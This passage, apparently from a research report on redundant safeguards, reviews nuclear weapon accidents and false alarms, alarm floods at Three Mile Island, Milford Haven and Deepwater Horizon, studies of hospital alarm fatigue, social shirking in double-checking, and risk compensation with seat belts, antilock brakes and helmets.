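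*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) made public an internal film in which Sandia's engineers said that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch but one had operated. Both descriptions are true, but Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was more alarmed and said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

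Sources also count the safeguards differently. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) cites a Sandia engineer who found that three of four had failed, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says five of six. Neither count is a good measure of how close the bomb came to a nuclear explosion. Once the pin was out, the generator, pressure switches and timer could not have stopped this kind of accident, because they were designed to operate when a bomb fell from an aircraft. Only the pin and the cockpit switch protected against an accidental drop, and the switch worked.

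The harder part of the dispute is how reliable that switch was. According to the Sandia film, switches of this type had operated by accident in some 30 incidents. Nobody can turn that number into a probability without knowing how many switches were in use and for how long. The other bomb gives more cause for concern. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts, and another necessary part had never received power because the bomb's parachute had not opened. According to a 1987 review that Wellerstein quotes, this bomb's ordinary explosives went off. The Union of Concerned Scientists says only that the bomb broke apart, which fits better with Sandia's detailed examination of the switch soon after the accident.

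Goldsboro also shows that the two demands on nuclear weapons do not always conflict. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, had complained about the cords in 1959 because he wanted an arrangement that suited his crews better. A program to remove them had already begun when the aircraft crashed, and Sandia's investigators urged the Air Force to speed it up.

Later bombs had better safeguards, including devices designed to prevent detonation if the weapon was dropped or caught fire. In his review in The American Scholar, Sagan praised the Sandia engineers who won approval for such devices, often over the objections of Air Force officials who feared a loss of readiness. Sagan, the scholar best known for warning about redundancy, thus treated these additions as real improvements.

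### Two readings of the same record

The false alarms have something in common that a list of failures would miss:

| False alarm | Safeguard at fault | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Backup lines through one relay station | Radio contact through a bomber |
| Duluth, 1962 | Linked sabotage alarms | A call to Duluth and a car on the runway |
| Moorestown, 1962 | Test tape | A report that nothing had exploded |
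| November 1979 | Computer test | Satellites and radars |
| June 1980 | Line check | Satellites, radars and officers' judgment |

In every case, people ended the alarm by checking a source that did not share the fault. Most of these sources were safeguards too. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself, so one error is unlikely to affect both. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms on the US and the Soviet or Russian sides, and three of them were resolved because satellites showed no sign of an attack. But satellites can also cause false alarms. In 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds made a Soviet satellite report five American missiles, and the officer on duty told his commanders that it was a false alarm before he could be sure.

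According to Blair (2014), at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in accidents or other incidents between 1950 and 1968, and none produced a full nuclear explosion. If each incident had carried a 1 in 100 chance of a full explosion, this record would have been almost impossible. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of no explosion would still have been about 30 percent. The record therefore rules out a high average risk per incident, but not a level of risk that most people would find alarming.

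The warning system also filtered out nearly all its false signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 and 147 about possible threats. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final stage, which would have brought in the president. They wrote that the June alerts had "in no way" brought the country close to starting a nuclear war. Borning, a critic of relying on computers for such decisions, agreed that the country had been nowhere near a launch.

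The GAO judged the same false warnings more harshly, saying they had "nearly caused an international crisis". Sagan argued that the alerts might have gone differently if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political confrontation. Borning shared this worry. Each side watched the other's forces, so an American alert could prompt a Soviet one, which would then seem to confirm the original warning. In effect, the two arsenals formed a single system that became more tightly coupled in a crisis. The Pentagon detected no Soviet reaction on June 3, but relations were worse in some other years. The 1962 cases show that a crisis can also remove the usual checks.

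The absence of an accidental war is weaker evidence of safety than the absence of an accidental explosion, because there were far fewer occasions when a war could have started by accident. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the world would still have had an 82 percent chance of surviving them all. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, but the calculation shows that 20 escapes are too few to distinguish a very safe system from a fairly dangerous one.

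Sagan wrote that the military had controlled its weapons "with less success than we knew" but with more than people should have expected. In *More Will Be Worse*, he warned that helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer could backfire by giving them misplaced confidence. This warning applies his argument about overcompensation to governments.

The archives can't show whether the warning system as a whole made war less likely, because its main purpose was to deter an attack and nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked. They are more useful for judging particular designs. Testing on a separate computer or relaying messages from an unarmed aircraft would have given much the same protection with less danger. Some safeguards also made it possible to give up more dangerous ones. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that better warning now allowed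 SAC to keep its bombers on the ground instead of flying them with nuclear weapons on board. But crews then had to prepare for takeoff at any sign of an attack, even one that was probably false.

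## Studies of operators: alarm floods and alarm fatigue

Control room operators and nurses receive far more warnings than SAC's bomber crews did, and they usually have to decide which ones need a response. An alarm that only provides information can still do harm by distracting people from a more important alarm or by leading them to believe that alarms seldom matter.

### How sensible alarms fail together

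An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Suppose a cooling pump stops. Flow drops, a tank empties and pipes heat up, and each change sets off an alarm that a designer had good reason to install. The operator needs to know about the pump, but its alarm is now one of twenty. If it takes 15 seconds to read an alarm and judge whether it matters, twenty alarms take five minutes and a hundred take 25 minutes.

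Each of these alarms is useful when few others are sounding, so it would look useful to a designer who considered it alone. But they all depend on the same operator's attention, so a flood makes many of them ineffective at once, like a common-cause failure.

Alarm fatigue develops more slowly than an alarm flood. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) quotes an international standard for medical equipment that describes the result as a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response. Suppose a monitor checks a patient once a minute, never misses an emergency, and gives a false alarm on only 1 percent of checks. That is still about 14 false alarms a day. If the patient has an emergency once in 100 days, only about one alarm in 1,400 is real. Someone who ignores these alarms is nearly always right, as is someone who approves an AI agent's actions without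 reading them when almost all are harmless.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so when they lost their water supply, the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as designed, and a few seconds later the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

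The operators' light for this valve showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. The light was off, so they assumed the valve had closed.

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told investigators, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The panel was hard to read even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

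About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two large emergency pumps, which sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that controls its pressure, and thought the reactor had plenty of water. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the system. After about two and a half minutes they shut off one emergency pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the tank. The level rose further, and the operators began draining water out.

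The crew had several signs of the leak. Under their procedures, a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe indicated that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor remembered readings of just over 200°F on normal days, so the crew dismissed the heat. At 4:11 an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building, but the crew did not recognize this as a sign of a leak from the reactor either. They had no instrument that directly showed how much water covered the fuel, whereas NORAD's officers had been able to check false warnings of nuclear attack against satellites and radars.

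Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22, but nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. By then as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water, and parts of it had probably reached 3,500°F or more.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) blamed the accident on poor training, confusing procedures, and a control room with no way to suppress unimportant alarms. The instruments showed pressure and temperature separately, so operators had to work out that the combination meant the water was boiling. The commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause.

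The failure was also less surprising than it seemed that night. Operators at another plant had already made the same mistake and turned off emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, had urged the company to send out clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately analyzed how the water level could rise while the pressure fell. According to the Kemeny Commission, neither engineer's work led to a warning to the utilities.

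The alarms did not cause the accident, because the valve would have stuck without them and the water level would still have misled the crew. Two other safeguards, the relief valve and the rule against filling the tank, come closer to being causes, because the valve let the water out and the rule gave the operators a reason to turn off the pumps. A reactor needs some way to relieve pressure, but the valve did not have to open so often. Plants of this design later changed their settings so that the reactor shuts down before the pressure is high enough to open the valve.

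The Kemeny Commission wrote that, given the deficiencies it had listed, such an accident was "eventually inevitable". It thought a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have helped significantly. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable even with better control rooms, which would only make them rarer. One accident can't settle the disagreement, but the earlier near miss and the ignored memo fit the Commission's view better.

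### Milford Haven

On the morning of July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disturbed several of its units. The operators kept one unit running. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, one of that unit's control valves was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island. Liquid built up behind the valve and overfilled a drum in the system that burned off waste gas. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe broke and about 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

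The official investigation counted 275 alarms for two operators in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms were poorly ranked, and the screens gave no overview of the process that might have shown the operators where the liquid was going. The HSE summary concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

However, the flood was partly a result of the accident already under way, because a plant in serious trouble sets off alarms whatever the operators do. The operators had been struggling for hours before those 11 minutes. HSE also blamed the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and a modification the company had made without assessing its consequences. Shutting the unit down earlier would probably have prevented the explosion, even with the same alarm system.

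### The silenced alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, people silenced some alarms because of false alarms. On April 20, 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), the electronics technician Mike Williams testified that he had found the fire alarm system "inhibited" about a year earlier. In this mode, the control panel would show a problem, but no general alarm would sound across the rig. Williams said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He last complained three days before the explosion.

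According to Fox News, Transocean, the rig's owner, responded that someone on the bridge always decided when to sound the general alarm, and that too many false alarms can themselves be dangerous. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) supported part of each account. It repeated the testimony that crews routinely inhibited a number of detectors, and found that someone had to sound the general alarm by hand.

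It is therefore unclear how much difference the silencing made. Officers on the bridge received a series of gas alarms at about 9:50 p.m. One officer turned a camera toward the drill floor to find the source, another took a call from the drill crew, and the first explosion followed almost at once. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012) says both major explosions came before anyone sounded the general alarm. An automatic alarm might have given some workers a little time to get away. But the drill crew already knew the well was out of control, and the report called ignition "all but inevitable" once so much gas had surrounded the rig.

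The decision not to automate the response to a different set of alarms may have mattered more. Gas detectors at the engines' air inlets alerted the bridge but did not stop the engines or close the inlets, and an engine may have ignited the gas. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 13 of the rig's 27 flammable gas detectors could trigger automatic action, but those at the engine rooms could not. The rig used its engines to hold its position over the well, so a spurious shutdown could have let it drift. Someone had to confirm the danger and then shut the engines down, but nobody did that night. The U.S. Coast Guard found that nobody had trained the crew to know when to shut them down.

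gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, an article in the maritime press, calls this choice a catch-22. People may be overwhelmed in a rare blowout, while a computer may shut the rig down for no reason. The choice resembles the one between detectors that act alone and detectors that must agree, except that the second detector here is a person who has seen many false alarms. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommended that crews inhibit an alarm only with a senior officer's approval. This would make silencing alarms harder, but it would not make false alarms any rarer.

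### Counting alarms in hospitals

Hospitals provide better data than accident inquiries, because researchers can record thousands of alarms on ordinary days. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds, and their monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The researchers put the rate of audible alarms at 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes.

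Four nurses with research training then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 percent of them false. Many of the true ones needed no treatment. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes that ended too soon to need treatment.

The manufacturer had set the monitors to report several conditions silently, including a fast heartbeat, a slow heartbeat, and a three-second pause between beats. The hospital had given these conditions audible alarms, presumably because each change seemed safer, which added to the noise.

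More recent papers describe much the same problem. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, more than 80 percent of them requiring no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method* puts the share of alarms that require action below 23 percent. Researchers count alarms in different ways, and an alarm can be true without requiring action, so these figures don't show whether hospitals have become noisier.

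A monitor can be set well even if few of its alarms are useful. If one alarm in 100 is a real emergency and each takes a minute to check, nurses spend 100 minutes checking alarms for each emergency they catch, which most people would consider worthwhile. But this reasoning depends on nurses checking the hundredth alarm as promptly as the first.

### Whether false alarms slow people down

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested that assumption at a children's hospital. They put up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for a total of 210 hours. Of the alarms for patients' conditions, 13 percent required action in intensive care and 1 percent on the general ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded in a room without any staff, the researchers timed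 how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared this time with how many alarms from the same child had required no action in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times estimated by their statistical model.

| Earlier alarms that required no action | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
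| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The model obscures an odd pattern in response times on the ward. After 80 or more such alarms, nurses responded to half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after few alarms. But a quarter of the new alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes after few alarms. Nurses were therefore not slower across the board, but they left some alarms unanswered for much longer.

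These results are correlations. A nurse with several demanding patients may hear more alarms and also have less time to answer them. A child who sets off 80 alarms may be healthy and moving around, and a nurse who has just checked on the child may reasonably wait. The sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, and Bonafide and colleagues wrote only that alarm fatigue may explain their results.

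The same researchers published a larger study in 2017. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* gives an average response time of more than ten minutes. But HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses reached the room in 1.2 minutes when the monitor indicated a lethal heart rhythm, so they were evidently using judgment. They also became about 15 percent slower with each hour of a shift, which suggests ordinary tiredness as well as alarm fatigue.

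According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses with less than a year's experience were among the fastest to respond. The researchers suggested that years of exposure to useless alarms may matter more than exposure in the previous two hours, which the 2015 study had measured. The new nurses' speed fits this explanation, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognizing alarms that can wait. Only 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms required action, probably too few to show whether slow responses harmed anyone.

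The causal evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers can control how many alarms are false. In one experiment cited by Bonafide and colleagues, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers' work on a task with alarms of varying reliability. The share of alarms that most volunteers answered was close to the share that were true. If a quarter of alarms are true and people answer a random quarter of all alarms, they miss about three-quarters of the real dangers. The experiment shows that false alarms can cause people to ignore alarms, but the volunteers were not responsible for patients and had much less experience than nurses.

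### Limits on alarm rates

After Milford Haven, British industry produced a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, first published in 1999. It advises that an operator can comfortably handle an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and that more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, up to ten alarms should be manageable and more than 100 is definitely excessive. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, gives similar targets. It treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and recommends that a system spend less than 1 percent of its time in one.

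The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times the rate that ISA-18.2 defines as a flood. The nurse with two patients in San Francisco would get about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes, more than the two that the standard gives as the most an operator can manage over long periods. But the standard is meant for control rooms, where an alarm is supposed to mean that the operator must act.

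That definition may be more useful than the numerical limits, because it gives designers a reason to reject an alarm. If an operator has nothing to do when it sounds, the information belongs on a screen or in a log. A plant can also meet the limits by turning off an annoying but important alarm. The limits come mainly from judgments about how quickly people can work, and nobody has shown that plants just inside them have fewer accidents than plants just outside.

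### Whether fewer alarms lead to better outcomes

Alarm fatigue has probably contributed to deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart stopped after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths. Like accident reports, these sources leave out patients saved by alarms, so they can't show that removing alarms would save lives.

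Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, for example by making monitors wait a few seconds before sounding, in case the problem passes. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) observed an intensive care unit and calculated that a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds of the alarms that staff ignored or that achieved nothing. It would also delay every real alarm by 19 seconds, which matters little where nurses take minutes to arrive but more for a patient whose heart has stopped.

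Whalen and colleagues (2014) widened the heart-rate alarm limits on a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center. They also silenced minor alarms, but made the remaining ones more urgent so that a nurse had to come and check. Audible alarms fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. The hospital found no harm from missed alarms, and emergency calls for resuscitation fell by half. However, the researchers compared one unit with its own past, and a single unit has so few of these emergencies that the number could have halved by chance.

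Short staff meetings about the children with the most alarms had less effect. The research group that had filmed the nurses tested them on some hospital units in a randomized trial, reported in 2018. Alarms fell for the children whom staff discussed, but the units as a whole did not become quieter than the comparison units because staff had discussed too few children.

Industrial projects usually have the same gap in their evidence. Engineers can show within weeks that a plant has fewer alarms, but explosions are so rare that it might take decades to tell whether a single plant has become safer.

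Hospital studies that changed the monitoring itself offer better evidence about patients. Taenzer and colleagues (2010) added continuous oxygen monitors to a surgical ward and set the alarm limits low enough to prevent most false alarms. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 patients discharged, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. Neither rate changed on two similar wards without the new monitors. The researchers did not assign the wards at random, but this is fairly good evidence that adding an alarm can make patients safer if false alarms are rare.

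Mahant and colleagues (2021) tested the opposite change in a randomized trial of 229 infants recovering from bronchiolitis, a common lung infection. Half had their oxygen levels monitored continuously, and the rest had them checked every few hours. The two groups spent about the same time in the hospital and had similar safety outcomes, and nurses preferred the occasional checks. Continuous monitoring had no measurable benefit for these infants, who were already out of danger, but the trial was too small to detect a small difference in the risk of death.

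## Behavioral research: false confidence and shared responsibility

Nurses may respond slowly to alarms because so many have been false. But people can also take less care when a safeguard works well, by leaving problems to others (social shirking) or taking more risks (overcompensation). Researchers have tested both by comparing people who have a partner or a protective device with people who have neither.

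### Two pilots over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reports that the pilots detected the helicopters on radar, could not identify them electronically, and twice reported unknown contacts to the crew of an AWACS radar plane. That crew knew Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots. Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once, probably too fast and too far away to see their markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman could not identify them but did not say so, and each pilot fired a missile.

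Scott Snook, an Army officer, argued in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that each pilot relied on the other. In his account, both pilots looked, but only the lead made an identification, and it was wrong. The wingman trusted that identification, and the lead took the wingman's vague reply as confirmation.

Air Force investigators also blamed unclear guidance, poor coordination between Army and Air Force flights, and the AWACS crew's mistakes. Officials told GAO that the pilots had no need to hurry, and one thought rivalry with F-16 pilots might explain their rush to shoot. The second pilot was a cause of the accident only if the lead pilot would have held fire without what he took for confirmation. A pilot flying alone might have made the same mistake and fired.

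### Bystanders

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students in separate rooms join a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the 13 students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the voice cut out about two minutes later. So did 62 percent of the 26 students who thought one other person was listening, and 31 percent of the 13 who thought four others were.

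But the victim needs only one person to act. The formula used for guards at a nuclear site gives the victim an 86 percent chance of help with two bystanders who each respond 62 percent of the time, and an 84 percent chance with five who each respond 31 percent of the time. The extra bystanders would have made almost no difference to whether the victim was helped by the end of the seizure, but they would have delayed help. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a victim with one bystander had about a 50 percent chance of having been helped, while a victim with five had none.

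Later researchers confirmed that individuals help less when others are present. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that helping fell by an average of about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. The effect was smaller when the emergency seemed dangerous.

Outside the laboratory, larger crowds may even make help more likely. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were present. Busy places may differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the extra people did not necessarily cause the difference. But unlike the students in their separate rooms,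 people in a street can see whether anyone has stepped in.

### Watching a machine in pairs

Control rooms often have two people monitoring the same automatic system. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to compare an automatic controller's decisions with the raw data, which they could do up to 144 times. People working alone made an average of 112 full checks, while those who believed a partner was also checking averaged 85. Together, the two partners covered 125 decisions. This was not significantly more than one person covered alone, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a useful gain.

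*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a larger pair of experiments, found that the loss disappears when people expect feedback on their own performance. People who expected an evaluation only of the team's result found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and two of them together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and two of them together caught more failures than one person. Expecting the feedback was enough, since it was to come only after the experiment.

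People may also shirk when their partner is a machine. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* describes an experiment in which inspectors detected fewer defects when teamed with a robot. The researchers noted that shirking is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, where participants know someone is watching. The researchers expected motivation to fall further over longer, routine shifts with little feedback.

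*Automation*, Skitka's study for NASA, tested whether an unreliable warning aid was worth having. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, and half of the students had an aid that flagged 94 of the 100 events they had to respond to. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.2 for students without it. But across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 and the others to 84. The aid made people less watchful but still had a net benefit, provided that the six unflagged events mattered no more than the rest.

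In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs did not miss fewer events or follow fewer of the aid's wrong instructions. Students who had learned about these two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect.

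### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. A randomized trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested this practice with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who prepared simulated doses containing deliberate errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66 percent of the errors. Pairs of nurses who each checked separately caught 78 percent, but took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

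The benefit of double-checking depended on experience. Among experienced nurses, it raised the share of errors caught from 63 to 83 percent. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the share fell from 73 to 67 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These newer nurses also showed the clearest shirking. Their detection rate was 26 percent higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They may have expected the second nurse to catch whatever they missed.

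The table compares these results with what would have happened if people in a group had been as careful as people working alone and had made mistakes independently.

| Task | One person alone | Group, if nobody shirked | Group, actual or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a seizure, two bystanders | 85% | 98% | 86% (estimated) |
| Reporting a seizure, five bystanders | 85% | Almost 100% | 84% (estimated) |
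| Checking an automatic controller, two people | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| Catching medicine errors, two nurses | 66% | 89% | 78% |

In the last two rows, adding a second person produced about half the expected gain. Shirking may not explain the whole shortfall, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, and a second nurse is likely to miss them too.

Sagan's guard model assumed that each added guard would lower everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The first partner lowered each person's response rate by more than that, 23 points in the seizure experiment and 19 in the chemical plant. But the next three bystanders in the seizure experiment lowered it by only about 10 points each, so five bystanders did about as well as one, whereas five of Sagan's guards do much worse than one.

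Other research on double-checking has had less clear results. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses in a simulation but still missed many. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, 33 percent of pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of nurses working alone. A review of 13 hospital studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found the evidence insufficient, and none of the studies had measured harm to patients. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology and found none in which two people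 detected more errors than one.

Defenders of double-checking read the hospital evidence differently. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that all seven studies comparing error rates found fewer errors with a double check. Both sides can be right, because small studies may all find the same effect without any one being conclusive. Neither side has shown that a second checker generally makes things worse.

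A second checker can cause harm in a particular case, though. PSQH mentions a study in which an experienced second nurse talked a less experienced colleague out of acting on a suspected error. The less experienced nurse might have caught that error alone.

How a hospital organizes the check also matters. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed check does not show that the two nurses checked independently, since one may have told the other what to expect. Precise instructions can help. ECRI cites a simulation in which second nurses caught 15 percent of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 percent with one that told them to verify the patient's identity.

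### Radar and the English Channel

Perrow claimed that radar let ships take greater risks. A captain who can see other ships through fog has less reason to slow down, and arriving on time is worth money. Figures in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea* (Phillips, 1975) seem to support him. The English Channel area had 60 collisions in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight. Phillips thought overconfidence in radar was a likely reason and wrote that sailors would do better to "go back to fog horns alone".

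A 57 percent increase in collisions is probably too large to be chance, but it could have happened without anyone becoming more reckless. A collision involves two ships, so the number of possible pairs matters, and it grows with the square of the number of ships. If 25 percent more ships had been in the Channel at any one time, there would have been 56 percent more possible pairs, which alone could account for nearly the whole increase.

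Ships also grew larger and harder to stop, which would tend to cause more collisions. In 1967, ships in the Dover Strait began using separate lanes for each direction, which would tend to prevent collisions. Many ships had radar well before 1963, so the Channel figures do not compare a period without radar to a period with it. For example, both the *Stockholm* and the *Andrea Doria* were using radar when they collided off Massachusetts in 1956.

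A better test would compare collisions per encounter for ships with and without radar, in fog and in clear weather. If captains were overcompensating, the ships with radar should have done worse than expected mainly in fog, when they had the most to gain from keeping up speed.

### Peltzman and car safety rules

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument about overcompensation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman used trends from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about as many had died with them. His figures over time suggested that fewer people in cars had died but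 more pedestrians had, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

Peltzman's conclusion depended on how well the old trends predicted deaths in years when traffic, drivers and vehicles were all changing. Critics also objected that his totals included deaths involving motorcycles and other vehicles that the rules did not cover. Drivers also can't easily respond to a device they never notice. They feel a seat belt on every trip, but few know whether their steering column would collapse in a crash.

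Riskier behavior can reduce, cancel or reverse a safeguard's benefit. The more effective the safeguard, the more extra risk people must take to cancel its benefit. If a device halves the chance of dying in a crash, drivers who crash 20 percent more often still have 40 percent fewer deaths, and they would have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit. But if the device lowers the chance of death by only 10 percent, a rise in crashes of about 11 percent would cancel it.

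People outside the car gain nothing from the device, so any extra crashes only harm them. In a hypothetical town, 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die each year. If the device halved deaths per crash for people in cars, and crashes of every kind rose by 20 percent, 60 people in cars and 24 pedestrians would die. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 84, but four more pedestrians would die each year.

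### Later evidence on belts, brakes and helmets

Later research on seat belts did not support Peltzman's claim of a complete offset. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared US states that passed seat belt laws at different times and saw different increases in belt use. Greater belt use reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that wearing belts made drivers more careless, which should have raised deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

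A small offset is still possible. In *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation* (1988), Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts with or without a seat belt. Those who wore a belt from the start drove no faster than those who did not. But people who switched from no belt to a belt increased their speed more than people who did not switch. Drivers may react more to a change in protection than to protection they have always had.

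The best example of a complete offset comes from taxis in Munich. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety through Technical Measures?*, compared cabs from one company with and without antilock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Over three years, the cabs with antilock brakes had no fewer accidents. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers found that the drivers of these cabs took sharper turns and drove less carefully in other ways. Taxi drivers can feel how the brakes differ, and they earn more by finishing a trip sooner.

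*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether wearing a helmet leads cyclists to take more risks. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Many of the studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who did not. Careful people may be more likely to choose a helmet, which could hide a small increase in risk-taking.

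Gamble and Walker (2016) avoided that problem in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults*. They had 80 adults play a gambling game on a computer while wearing an eye tracker attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap. The people in helmets took more risks, although the helmet could not protect them from losing the game. The result suggests that a feeling of safety can affect people without their reasoning about the danger, but a computer game is poor evidence of how they would ride in traffic.

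### When people take less care

Hedlund (2000), in *Risky Business*, argued that people compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have a reason to change their behavior, and if they are free to do so. The Munich taxi drivers met all four conditions. A hidden steering column fails the first condition because drivers do not notice it, and a cyclist who does not want to go faster fails the third. A speed limiter could have removed some of the taxi drivers' freedom to offset the benefit of their brakes.

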